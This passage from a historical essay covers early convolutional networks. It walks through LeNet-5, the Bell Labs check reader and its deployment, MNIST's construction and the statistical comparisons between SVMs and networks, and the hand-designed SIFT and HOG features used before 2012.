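Later work in vision dropped the procedure almost completely. In an interview reposted as *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems can't do?* (2015), LeCun said that "good old supervised learning" with convolutional networks, which researchers had had for over 20 years, was what worked in the end. Collecting more labelled data worked better than the unsupervised methods, and industry's applications were all supervised. LeCun did not expect supervised learning to stay dominant, and in language it didn't, because large language models learn first from unlabelled text. But all their layers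 are trained at once, so only the procedure's use of unlabelled data lasted.

### Forecasts without dates

Vapnik made a dated prediction in 1995, but the supporters took much longer to make one. The 1998 forecast depends on data and computers but doesn't specify how much of either, and the 2007 chapter describes research on deep networks as a field in its infancy. LeCun made the clearest dated forecast in 2011, in a talk called "In five years, all of you will be learning your features" at an MIT workshop on the future of computer vision. He described the talk in the 2014 interviews that KDnuggets summarised, adding that he had been wrong because it took only three years. The forecast was good, and risky to make in front of people who had built careers on designing features. But it came only a year before AlexNet, when the data and graphics cards he had been waiting for already existed.

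The claim that neural networks would win given enough data and computing was hard to refute because it didn't specify how much was enough. When a network lost on Caltech-101, its supporters could answer that a few thousand images were too few. They turned out to be right, but they could have given the same answer after any defeat. A more specific prediction would have been testable, such as that a convolutional network would beat hand-designed features given a million labelled photographs and a month of computing. The ImageNet contest eventually provided a test of that kind. If a carefully trained network of AlexNet's size had lost there by a wide margin, "not enough data" would have been a very weak excuse.

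Someone could have refuted the argument about local comparison earlier by finding a single general-purpose similarity function that coped with shifts, lighting and clutter across many kinds of object. That would have shown that real images don't have the structure of parity. Bengio and LeCun pointed out that people had been looking for such a function for almost 50 years, and that even digits had proved difficult. The belief in pretraining was the easiest to test, because the test only required training a deep plain network from random weights for long enough. Schmidhuber's group in Lugano did that on graphics cards in 2010.

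## What the bank check readers showed

It took years to find out whether the supporters' forecasts were right, but by the summer of 1996 American banks were already using one of their systems, the Bell Labs check reader. This was the kind of concrete application that Bienenstock and Geman had found scarce two years earlier. It is harder to say whether the check reader also showed that networks were a better method, because the banks bought a complete machine and the network was only one part of it.

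### LeNet-5 layer by layer

LeNet-5 takes in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through seven layers. The characters are at most 20 by 20 pixels, and the wide margin lets a corner or the end of a stroke fall in the centre of the area that the higher units cover.

| Layer | What its units do | Output | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Apply six 5 by 5 filters to the image | 6 maps, 28 by 28 | 156 |
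| S2 | Sum each 2 by 2 block, then rescale | 6 maps, 14 by 14 | 12 |
| C3 | Apply sixteen 5 by 5 filters to groups of S2 maps | 16 maps, 10 by 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | Sum each 2 by 2 block, then rescale | 16 maps, 5 by 5 | 32 |
| C5 | Combine everything in S4 | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| F6 | Combine everything in C5 | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| Output | Measure the distance to a stored pattern for each character | 10 numbers | 0 at first |

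Layers C5 and F6 contain 97% of the network's 60,000 weights. The small filters in layers C1 and C3, which replace hand-designed features, contain fewer than 1,700.

Only one of the sixteen C3 filters takes input from all six S2 maps. Six use three maps each and nine use four. LeCun and colleagues did this partly to save connections, but mainly because different inputs push the filters towards learning different things.

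The output layer is unusual by later standards. For each character, LeCun and colleagues drew a stylised picture 7 pixels wide and 12 high, coded it as 84 values of +1 or −1, and stored it as the weights $w_{ij}$ of that character's output unit. If $x_j$ are the 84 numbers from F6, the unit for character $i$ computes

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{84} (x_j - w_{ij})^2$$

A small $y_i$ means a good match, so the output works as a penalty. Characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero, have similar pictures, so they get similar penalties. A later stage can then use context to correct a mix-up between them. An ink blot that resembles no character can get a high penalty from every unit.

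The check reader used a version of LeNet-5 that recognized 95 printable characters and had an extra class for rubbish. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) reports 336 units in layer F6 instead of 84, bringing the total to about 90,000 weights. *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2005) gives 60,000 for the same product.

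### One check through the machine

Bottou and Le Cun illustrate the system with a check for $3.45. The amount in figures appears as "$ *** 3.45". The check also has the amount in words, ending in "45/xx", and a printed warning that it is not valid above $10,000.00. The system looks only for the amount in figures.

A field locator first searches for rectangles that might hold the amount, using conventional image analysis such as grouping connected ink and measuring its density. It gives each rectangle a penalty based on position, size and shape. On this check it forwards three candidates: the real amount, the $10,000.00 and the "45/xx". It does not choose among them, because on many business checks it is very hard to tell which string is the amount without reading them all.

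A segmenter then cuts each candidate into pieces of ink. One of its rules drops lines from the top of the field. When a line meets ink, it slides along the edge of the stroke until it can go no further, then cuts straight down. This can separate two zeros that touch. The segmenter is designed to make too many cuts, and a piece may be a whole character or half of one, so the system evaluates different ways of joining neighbouring pieces. Four pieces can be grouped in up to eight ways, and each additional piece doubles that maximum.

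LeNet-5 scores every piece and every joined group against its 96 classes. In the illustration, reading one shape as a 3 carries a penalty of 0.1, and reading a shape as a B carries one of 23.6. Penalties have an advantage here over ordinary probabilities, which must add up to one for each piece. With probabilities, half of an 8 would have to count as some character, and the system could not indicate that the cut was wrong. Bottou and Le Cun avoided this by not normalising the scores until the end.

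A grammar of check amounts now removes every string that is not a well-formed amount, including dates. The $10,000.00 is well-formed, so the system has to rely on penalties to reject it. The system adds up the penalties along each remaining path, from the choice of field to the last character, and picks the path with the lowest total.

It then decides whether to trust the answer. If $c_k$ is the total penalty of path $k$, the confidence is

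$$\frac{e^{-c_{best}}}{\sum_k e^{-c_k}}$$

If the best reading of a check has a penalty of 0.7 and the only alternative has a penalty of 3.0, the confidence in the best reading is 91%. If the alternative's penalty is 5.3, the confidence is 99%. When the confidence is below a chosen cut-off, the check goes to a human operator.

Bell Labs trained the network on 500,000 images of printed and handwritten characters, plus randomly distorted copies, and then on hand-labelled characters that the segmenter had cut from real checks. The training included bad cuts so that the network would learn to reject them. The researchers could in principle then have tuned the whole chain together on complete checks labelled only with the correct amount, using backpropagation to raise the confidence ratio for that amount, but they had only a few thousand check images. Bottou and Le Cun write that the team adjusted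 only the network's last layer and some scaling factors for the grammar, and copied the settings of the field locator and segmenter from an earlier, hand-tuned check reader.

### Half the checks, with one in a hundred wrong

Banks considered an automatic reader worth buying if it read 50% of checks correctly with less than 1% wrong, leaving people to type in the other 49%. According to Le Cun and colleagues, the Bell Labs system read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong on a representative mixture of business and personal checks. It only just reached the threshold, and about one in fifty of the amounts it accepted was wrong, but it halved the typing, which was what the banks were paying for.

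The more detailed comparison covers 646 business checks that the software had sorted as machine-printed. The new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. Its predecessor read 68% correctly, rejected 31% and also got 1% wrong. Operators can trade rejections against errors by moving the cut-off, so a fair comparison needs equal error rates, as here. The new system read about 90 more checks correctly, which is far too many to be luck. The error rates are much less certain because 1% of 646 is only six or seven checks. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2%.

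This comparison was on print. The system for handwritten and personal checks came from earlier software that used the graph method in a more restricted way, and LeCun and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for it. They report that systems integrators tested the reader independently in 1995 and found it better than other commercial readers, but they don't give scores or name the competitors.

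### How much of it was the network

LeCun and colleagues gave three causes for the jump from 68% to 82%. The network was bigger and had more training data. The new design used the grammar of amounts much more efficiently. And it made testing rules of thumb and tuning the system much easier, a point they called more important than it seems. They added that global training had mattered little, because it had touched only a small subset of the weights. That remark is a striking one, since the paper's abstract credits global training techniques with a share in the record accuracy. (The technique did more elsewhere: on handwritten words from pen computers, training at the word level cut word errors from 4.6% to 3.2%.)

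Both supporters and sceptics can find evidence in this list. Supporters expected a bigger network with more data to do better. But "bigger" implies that the old system already had a network, so the comparison was between two neural network systems. The advantage over commercial rivals may have been over other networks too, since many rivals used them. The ease of tuning also fits the sceptics' argument about skilled engineering.

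The network arguably still mattered most. Reading "$3.45" requires getting five characters right. If the recogniser is right 99% of the time on each, and its mistakes are independent, it reads the whole amount correctly about 95% of the time. At 98% per character, that drops to about 90%. Halving the character error rate therefore roughly halves the number of wrong amounts, and no improvement in the grammar can fully make up for a poor recogniser. LeNet-5 also gave high penalties to bad cuts, without which the segmenter's excess cuts would have caused severe errors.

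By the same arithmetic, the network deserves only part of the credit. A recogniser with a 1% error rate on clean characters would get about 95% of short amounts right, but the full system accepted and read only half of a real mixture of checks. It didn't read the rest because characters were badly formed or touching, because it couldn't find the amount, or because it had to be cautious to stay within a 1% error limit. Most of the software for finding fields and cutting them into characters was hand-coded.

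Replacing only LeNet-5 with an SVM or a program that matched stored examples would have come closer to settling the question, but LeCun and colleagues report no such test for checks. The best rival methods performed nearly as well as the network on isolated digits, so the system might have done only a few points worse with one of them, though it would probably have run more slowly.

The check reader was strong evidence against the claim that neural networks only worked in demonstrations. It did little to decide between the two remaining views, that networks were a good tool for reading characters or that they would overtake other methods everywhere. A commercial check reader in 1996 was about as likely under either view, so the likelihood ratio was only slightly above one. The most useful evidence about the future was the gain from a bigger network and more data, but nobody measured it separately.

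### Millions a month, or a tenth of all checks

Accounts of how widely the reader was used differ by more than a factor of ten. LeCun and colleagues write in the abstract of their 1998 paper that it reads several million checks a day, but in the introduction that it reads millions a month. Le Cun and colleagues had earlier written "per month", and Bottou and Le Cun did so again in 2005, in wording so similar that it may not reflect a new count. In *Neuristique s.a*, a page about the company behind the software, Bottou estimates that the system processed about 10% of all US checks over more than ten years. Cade Metz, in a book that Understanding AI quotes, puts the share at more than 10%, but only "at one point".

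*Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (Federal Reserve, 2007) puts the number of checks paid at 49.5 billion in 1995 and 41.9 billion in 2000. A straight line between the two gives about 45 billion for 1998. If "several million" means 5 million and a year has 250 banking days, the claims compare roughly as follows.

| Claim | Checks per banking day | Checks per year | Share of 1998 total |
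|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million a month | 240,000 | 60 million | 0.1% |
| 5 million a day | 5 million | 1.25 billion | 3% |
| A tenth of all US checks | 18 million | 4.5 billion | 10% |

The Federal Reserve also revised its estimate of how many checks Americans wrote, from about 50 billion a year (Federal Reserve, 2001) to 42.5 billion for 2000 (Federal Reserve, 2002). That uncertainty is small compared with the difference between a month and a day.

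So if the daily figure was right for 1998, the 10% figure was not yet true. Reading a tenth of all checks would have been a huge operation. The Richmond Fed reports that the Federal Reserve cleared almost 17 billion checks in 2000, and a tenth of all checks that year would have been a quarter as many. The 10% figure is more plausible for later years, because NCR and another vendor, OrboGraph, both sold large machines containing the reader, some NCR cash machines ran it on small embedded processors, and the number of checks kept falling. By 2006, a tenth of the total was only about 12 million per banking day. The 10% figure is believable as a peak but looks high as an average over a decade, and Bottou, who helped build the system, gives no count to support it.

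The checks "processed" also include those the machine rejected. If it rejected half of them, a 10% share means that people still typed in the amounts on about one US check in twenty after the machine had failed to read them. OrboGraph reports that in 1999 it deployed another company's neural network engine alongside its own conventional code, and that the pair read 60% to 75% of amounts. OrboGraph does not name the supplier, but Bottou's account suggests that the engine was the Bell Labs reader or a descendant.

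Which figure is right hardly matters for judging the method, because the difference between 3% and 10% of the market is mostly evidence about sales. Working in a thousand branches is a much harder test than reading 646 checks, and doing so for years shows that the system was reliable.

### The AT&T split

AT&T had bought NCR, a maker of cash registers and bank machines, while Bell Labs was working on character recognition. In a Twitter thread preserved in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, LeCun says the reader was first used in cash machines at a French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, about a year before banks began using the full system in 1995. The papers date its use in American banks from June 1996. AT&T broke itself up that year, and the project's staff were divided. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned their work into a product went to Lucent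 Technologies, the new equipment company, and the sales group went with NCR.

The split between AT&T and Lucent was messy for the whole laboratory. The Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, reported that Lucent kept most of the chemists and physicists while AT&T competed for the computer scientists and mathematicians. LeCun told Mitchell that the check project was in effect dissolved, which left him depressed for a while. According to the biography on his website, he became head of an image-processing department at AT&T Labs. There he and Bottou worked on DjVu, a way of compressing scanned pages for the web. The long 1998 paper on LeNet-5 and the check reader therefore appeared after LeCun, its lead author, had stopped working on both.

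The silence that followed was mainly due to a corporate reorganisation, which had nothing to do with how well convolutional networks worked. Outsiders could easily have taken the silence as a sign that the networks had reached their limit. LeCun recalls other reasons for it too, as neural networks were becoming unpopular anyway and the internet looked like the more interesting problem.

By LeCun's account, the patents made matters worse. Bell Labs had applied for two on convolutional networks, and he says that the lawyers gave both to NCR, where nobody knew what a convolutional network was, and that they expired in 2007. The patent records only partly match this. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition*, by Denker, Howard and colleagues, describes a design with separate averaging layers, which LeNet-5 also used. AT&T assigned that patent to NCR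 from 29 March 1996. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning network for character recognition*, also by Denker, Howard and colleagues, covers a design without those layers. Its record lists no transfer to NCR, and it lapsed in October 2003 because nobody had paid the fees.

LeCun left AT&T in early 2002 and went back to convolutional networks, first at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and from 2003 at New York University. He hoped nobody at NCR would realise that the company owned the patents on them, and nobody did.

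## What handwritten digits could prove

Bell Labs compared neural networks with SVMs on isolated digits, but it published no test of its check reader with an SVM in place of the network. Many other groups ran digit tests over the next ten years because they could all use the same images. By 2003 a convolutional network and an SVM were tied for the lowest error rate. Whether these scores proved anything depends on the images, how each side reduced its errors, and how much of the remaining difference was due to chance.

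### How MNIST was made

The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had one collection written by Census Bureau employees and another by high-school students. NIST intended researchers to train on the employees' digits and test on the students'. But the employees wrote far more neatly, so a bad score might only have meant that the students' writing was harder to read.

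In 1994 LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the students' digits with the employees'. They put the digits of half of the 500 students in the training set and those of the other half in the test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 images with employees' digits. They shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of a 28 by 28 frame. They released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test images.

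In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how MNIST was made closely enough to recover the 50,000 test images left out of the official release. They guess that the full test set was inconveniently slow to process on the computers of the time. They also found that just 48 employees wrote 4,999 of the 10,000 official test digits, and that these are so clean that most errors come from the 5,001 digits written by students. In practice, MNIST is therefore closer to a test on 5,000 images.

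### Scores from 1995 to 2003

*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) lists the published MNIST results up to 2006. The table below combines some of them with figures from LeCun and colleagues, Simard and colleagues, and Burges and Schölkopf's *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*.

| Year | System | Help beyond the original images | Test error |
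|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | SVM of Cortes and Vapnik | None | 1.1% |
| 1995 | Boosted LeNet-4 | Distorted copies | 0.7% |
| 1997 | SVM of Burges and Schölkopf | None | 1.4% |
| 1997 | The same, with virtual support vectors | Shifted copies | 1.0% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | None | 0.95% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Distorted copies | 0.8% |
| 1998 | SVM with virtual support vectors and a new kernel | Shifted copies | 0.8% |
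| 2002 | SVM of DeCoste and Schölkopf | Straightened digits, shifted copies | 0.56% |
| 2003 | SVM from a group at Hitachi | Preprocessing | 0.42% |
| 2003 | Plain network of Simard and colleagues | Elastic distortions | 0.7% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network of Simard and colleagues | Elastic distortions | 0.4% |

Boosted LeNet-4 adds up the outputs of three networks. The second was trained on a mix containing many digits that the first misclassified, and the third on digits that the first two classified differently. The combined system's 0.7% error rate remained the record into the early 2000s.

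No system in the table had an error rate below 0.95% on the original images alone. Every system with a lower error rate relied on preprocessing or on extra training images that people made using their knowledge of handwriting.

### Virtual support vectors

Like an MLP, an SVM working from pixels has no built-in way of knowing that a shifted digit is still the same digit. Training on shifted copies of all 60,000 images would teach it, at the cost of a much larger optimisation problem. Burges and Schölkopf used the fact that only the support vectors determine an SVM's boundary to avoid most of that work:

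1. Train an ordinary SVM to separate one digit from the other nine, and keep only its support vectors. For the digit 0, that left 1,206 images.
2. Shift each of these by one pixel up, down, left and right. For the digit 0, this makes 4,824 "virtual" images.
3. Train a new SVM on the shifted images alone, then do the same for the other nine digits.

An image far from the boundary will usually still be far from it after being shifted by one pixel, so adding shifted copies of it would not help. Adding shifted copies of only the images near the boundary cut the error from 1.4% to 1.0% and only doubled the training time. Changing the kernel then reduced the error to 0.8%.

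Recognition became slower because many of the virtual images became support vectors themselves. The total across the ten classifiers rose from 19,523 to 44,444, and the machine has to compare each new digit with nearly all of them. In 2002, DeCoste and Schölkopf extended the method by straightening slanted digits and using 13 versions of each support vector: the original, its eight one-pixel shifts (including diagonal ones) and four two-pixel shifts.

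People could also build such knowledge into the kernel itself. Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001) did so in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, and their method beat virtual support vectors on a digit task. However, Walder and Lovell point out in *Homogenised Virtual Support Vector Machines* that the modified kernel required a lot of computation and still needed a version that would work at large scale.

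### Elastic distortions

For LeNet-5, LeCun and colleagues had made 540,000 extra images by shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting the originals. All of these changes keep straight lines straight. Real handwriting also wobbles, because the muscles of the hand do, and Simard and colleagues imitated this in 2003:

1. Give every pixel a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement, each between −1 and 1. Applied directly, these would scramble the digit.
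2. Smooth the displacements with a bell-shaped average of width $\sigma$, so that neighbouring pixels move together. If $\sigma$ is tiny the result is still noise, and if it is very large the whole digit slides in one direction.
3. Normalise the displacements and multiply them by a strength $\alpha$. The best settings for images 29 pixels wide were $\sigma = 4$ and $\alpha = 34$.
4. Work out each new pixel's shade by looking up the point in the old image to which its displacement leads.

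That point usually falls between pixels. Suppose a pixel's displacement is 1.75 to the right and 0.5 down, and the point lands between two upper pixels with values 3 and 7 and two lower ones with values 5 and 9. It is three quarters of the way across, which gives 6 along the top and 8 along the bottom, and halfway down, so the new value is 7.

The program made new distortions on every pass through the training set. Keysers estimates that it produced around 1,000 variants of each original, or about 50 million images for the 50,000 digits that Simard and colleagues trained on. A network can train on these one at a time and then discard them, whereas the SVMs of the period solved one optimisation problem over a stored set.

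Without distorted training images, the plain network got 1.6% of the digits wrong. The older distortions (shifts, slants and changes of scale) reduced this to 1.1%, and elastic ones reduced it to 0.7%. The convolutional network got 0.6% wrong with the older distortions, about the same as the 0.56% of DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM. It beat the SVM only with elastic distortions, which imitate handwriting better and reduced its error to 0.4%. The comparison would have been fairer if the SVM had also been trained with elastic distortions.

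### Whether 56 errors against 40 is a real gap

A test on a limited number of images measures a system's true error rate only roughly. If the true rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent images, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.008 \times 0.992}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0009$$

for a system that gets 0.8% wrong. That is 0.09 percentage points, or nine digits. The usual 95% range is two standard errors either way, so a system with 80 errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 0.62% to 0.98%. LeCun and colleagues themselves put the uncertainty at about 0.1 points. The 1998 scores of 0.8% for LeNet-5, 0.8% for the SVM and 0.7% for boosted LeNet-4 are therefore too close to rank.

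Between leading systems of the two kinds, the network's largest advantage is an error rate of 0.4% against 0.56%, or 40 errors against 56. If the two systems had been tested on separate sets of digits, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{56+40} \approx 9.8$ errors. The gap of 16 is 1.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

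But both systems were tested on the same digits, which allows a sharper comparison. Simard gave Keysers the network's answers, which contained 42 errors, a rate that Simard and colleagues had rounded to 0.4%. Keysers's lists of the misread digits show that both systems failed on 20 of them, which therefore favour neither. Of the rest, the SVM alone misread 36 and the network alone misread 22. The gap of 14 digits is 1.8 times its standard error of $\sqrt{36+22} \approx 7.6$. Keysers also drew many random samples from the test set, with repeats allowed, and estimated a 96% probability that the network was better.

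The gap between the network and the SVM is just large enough to meet the usual 95% standard, but only if it is the sole comparison. Yadav and Bottou explain that the required gap grows with the number of pairs tested. With two pairs, it would be 15 digits, and Keysers tested ten pairs. Keysers also warns that MNIST has no separate set for choosing settings, so some groups may have tuned their systems on the test images. Simard and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 10,000 training images. The network was probably better than the SVM, but the evidence is only about as strong as four or five heads in a row would be for a biased coin.

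Testing on the discarded images as well could have shown whether the gap between the two systems was due to chance. If both had kept the same error rates on all 60,000 test digits, the gap would have been 84 errors, more than four standard errors.

Yadav and Bottou used the recovered digits to recheck simpler systems, all trained without distorted copies. The error rate of a version of LeNet-5, a convolutional network, rose from 0.82% on the official test to 1.08% on the 50,000 recovered images. An SVM went from 1.47% to 1.80%, and a plain network from 1.61% to 2.02%. All three did worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. With this many images the uncertainty is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the convolutional network's lead over an ordinary SVM on raw pixels is real. It made 40% fewer errors. The near-tie between the two methods came after researchers had built knowledge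 of shifts into SVMs.

### A tie cannot rank the methods

Keysers compared four leading systems: the SVM, the network, and two programs that matched each digit with stored examples while allowing for differences in shape. These two programs made 63 and 54 errors, and the network's lead over the better one was not statistically significant. All four systems had special ways of handling variation in handwriting, and Keysers concluded that the choice of classifier seemed to matter somewhat less. The Hitachi SVM supports this conclusion, since its error rate after preprocessing was 0.42%, the same as the network's.

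The best methods also left little room for improvement. Keysers cites an estimate that people misread about 0.2% of the digits, though nobody had measured this on the whole test set. Some images could be either a 4 or a 9, whatever the label says, and all four systems misread the same eight images. When the best methods make around 50 errors and perhaps 20 are unavoidable, even a much better method can correct only about 30 more digits.

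MNIST could still identify weak methods. A classifier that draws only straight boundaries got 12% wrong, and giving each digit the label of the stored image with the most similar pixels got 5% wrong. But good methods all scored about 99%, so MNIST did little to distinguish them. On this reading, the digits give no reason to prefer either networks or SVMs for other tasks. Keysers suggested that the field promote new benchmarks for more complex problems.

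### The scrambled pixels

LeCun and colleagues called the SVM's accuracy remarkable because the method had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well with the pixels scrambled, as would a plain network. SVM researchers took this as praise. Walder and Lovell cite an earlier version of the remark, from 1995, when describing how SVMs had become established among the most effective classifiers. If a general method nearly matches a specialised one, the specialised design seems to add little.

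Machines that ignore which pixels are neighbours did well on MNIST, and this can be an argument for networks. Such machines can do well only if the task barely depends on which pixels are neighbours, and MNIST had removed most of that dependence by centring every digit and making them all the same size. LeCun and colleagues wrote that the value of coping with noise and distortion was not obvious in such an experiment. In real documents, stray marks and bad cuts between characters make reliable centring impossible. LeCun and colleagues estimated that LeNet-5 could still read a character when its size varied by up to a factor of two, when it moved up or down by half its height, or when it tilted by 30 degrees. If they were right, MNIST left out the conditions in which convolutional networks had the advantage.

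However, the remark applies only to ordinary SVMs. Making virtual support vectors requires knowing which pixels are neighbours, since moving a scrambled image by one pixel produces nonsense. The SVMs that scored 0.8% and 0.56% therefore also relied on knowledge of images, which they got from their training examples instead of from filters. A plain network can learn this from its examples too, and a very large one reached 0.35% that way in 2010, according to cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*.

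The case for neural networks based on computation and memory was stronger in 1998. An ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, and one with virtual support vectors needed twice that. LeNet-5 needed about 350,000. The SVM also had to store up to 15 million pixel values for its support vectors, while LeNet-5 stored 60,000 weights. Burges and Schölkopf replaced the support vectors with about a fiftieth as many artificial ones, which cut the computation to 650,000 multiplications and raised the error only from 1.0% to 1.1%. Even so, they conceded that SVMs were "not in this league yet" compared with LeNet-5 and boosted LeNet-4.

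LeCun and colleagues also had evidence that more data would help. They trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and the test error was still falling at 60,000. Several of its 82 remaining mistakes were digits that people could easily read but whose style was rare in the training set. They didn't plot this trend for the SVM, though, and more data helps other methods too. Keysers cites a 1994 study in which ten times the data roughly halved the error of a method that matches inputs with stored examples. The case for networks depended on them gaining more than other methods from the same extra data, and nobody had shown that on MNIST.

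### Predictions for larger problems

If results on digits could not rank good methods, they could not show how well networks would do on photographs. Keysers's observation might lead one to guess that the best results on any new task would come from whoever best described how its images vary, and that the choice of classifier would matter less. Shifts and wobbles in handwriting are easy to imitate, but nobody had a comparable way to turn a photograph of a dog into one of the same dog seen from the side. On this view, progress on photographs would depend on people designing better features.

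If the argument from scrambled pixels and computation is right, the gap between networks and SVMs should widen on harder images and larger training sets. An SVM that compares whole images should fall further behind on photographs, as it did on NORB's cluttered toys. With more training examples, an SVM usually collects more support vectors and becomes slower, while a network's size does not have to change. This limit on SVMs was less firm than it looked in 1998, since Loosli, Canu and Bottou, in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, later trained one on 8 million digit examples with a single processor.

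Both parts of that prediction concern an SVM that works directly from pixels. In computer vision, people usually designed the features first. The MNIST result closest to that practice was the Hitachi system, which combined preprocessing with an SVM and in 2003 did as well as the best network that learned its own filters.

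## Photographs and hand-designed features before 2012

Photographs vary in ways that are hard to imitate, so vision researchers mostly designed measurements that stay nearly the same when lighting or position changes a little. Two of these dominated from about 2005. David Lowe published the full version of SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) in 2004, and Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) in 2005. Both describe part of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a common type of paper in those years presented a new set of features and the improved score it achieved.

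### How SIFT and HOG describe an image

SIFT turns a patch of 16 by 16 pixels into 128 numbers:

1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the brightness of the pixel below from that of the pixel above. If the differences are 40 and 30, the brightness is changing by $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$ in a direction 37 degrees above the horizontal.
2. Divide the patch into 16 cells of 4 by 4 pixels. Each cell keeps eight totals, for directions 45 degrees apart, and every pixel adds its strength to the two nearest. The pixel in step 1 adds about 41 to the 45-degree total and 9 to the horizontal one.
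3. String the $16 \times 8 = 128$ totals together and scale them so that the list, as a vector, has length 1. Cut any entry above 0.2 down to 0.2 and scale again, so that one very strong edge cannot dominate.

Brightening the whole picture does not change the differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles every total, and the scaling undoes that. An edge that moves by a pixel usually stays in the same cell. Lowe therefore built into the arithmetic several facts about photographs that an MLP would have to learn from examples.

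A photograph yields hundreds or thousands of these descriptors, but a classifier needs one list of fixed length. In 2006 Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce made the conversion like this:

1. Compute a descriptor every eight pixels across the image.
2. Sort a large sample of descriptors from the training images into 200 clusters, and treat the centre of each cluster as a "visual word".
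3. Replace every descriptor with its nearest word. Count the words in the whole picture, in each quarter of it and in each sixteenth. That makes 21 regions with 200 counts each, or 4,200 numbers.
4. Train an SVM on these lists, with a kernel that measures how far two sets of counts overlap.

Later systems replaced the counts with Fisher vectors, which record how far the descriptors near each word lie from it on average and how widely they spread. With 256 words and 64 measurements per descriptor, one region is described by $2 \times 256 \times 64 = 32{,}768$ numbers, enough detail for a linear classifier.

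HOG applies the same idea to a whole object. To find a standing person, Dalal and Triggs took a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high, divided it into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and totalled each cell's edges in nine directions. They scaled the totals in overlapping blocks of four cells, which produced 3,780 numbers, and passed them to a linear SVM. The detector slid this window over the photograph at many sizes.

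In slides from a summer school, LeCun (2013) showed the standard object recognition system of 2006 to 2012 as three stages: fixed features such as SIFT or HOG, a middle stage learned without labels, and a classifier trained on labels. So the systems that competed with neural networks on photographs already learned a good deal from data. People designed the first stage by hand, and the dispute was over whether a network could learn a better one.

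### Who led on photographs

Caltech-101 was the usual test of whether a system could name the object in a picture. Systems learned from 30 labelled images of each category and then classified others. Lazebnik and colleagues got 64.6% right in 2006 with the method above. LeCun (2009), in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, wrote "OUCH!" on his slide to introduce the recognition rates of an ordinary convolutional network, which did very badly.

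That year Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun investigated the causes in *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* They built networks with two stages of filters and varied what happened between the filtering and the averaging. The old design averaged the responses straight after the S-shaped curve. The new one first took the absolute value of each response, then subtracted the local average and divided by the local spread. Taking absolute values matters because a filter may respond with +1 to an edge from dark to light and −1 to one from light to dark, and averaging the two gives zero, the same result as for a blank part of the image.

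They also varied how the filters got their weights. The table gives the share of Caltech-101 images that each version classified correctly.

| How the filters got their weights | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never trained | 8.8% | 62.9% |
| Random, then trained on labels | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Pretrained without labels, then trained on labels | 32.0% | 65.5% |

The new design more than doubled the score of a fully trained network and matched the 2006 SIFT system. But training the filters added only two or three points over random filters, which was awkward for anyone who thought learned features were the reason to use networks. On 3,000 images, nearly all the benefit came from operations that a person had chosen. The new operations resembled the steps in SIFT, which measure edges, discard the sign, pool over a small area and normalise.

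LeCun's laboratory, CBLL, worked with both learned and hand-designed features. It reports over 70% accuracy on Caltech-101 for a pretrained convolutional network and over 75% for a system that started from hand-designed SIFT features. So even a laboratory committed to learning features from pixels did better on this test with hand-designed ones. The SIFT system learned its middle stage, though, so the comparison concerns only the lowest level of features.

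PASCAL VOC, an annual European contest, was harder. Its photographs showed 20 kinds of everyday object, and in the detection task a system had to draw a box around each object. The most influential detector was the deformable part model of Pedro Felzenszwalb, Ross Girshick and colleagues. It used one HOG template for the whole object and several finer ones for its parts, which could shift from their usual positions, though shifting lowered the detection score. No convolutional network was among the leading systems, whose scores had almost stopped rising by 2012.

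ImageNet offered far more data. Li had calculated that students would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images, according to Understanding AI, but paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did it in two years. The contest used about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Because many photographs show more than one thing, the main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the system's five best guesses.

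Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winning entry, from the electronics company NEC, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, describes it as an SVM using SIFT and a second hand-designed feature that records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is. A group from Xerox won in 2011 with Fisher vectors and an error of 25.8%. Li found the progress so slight that she began to wonder whether the bet on a huge data set had failed.

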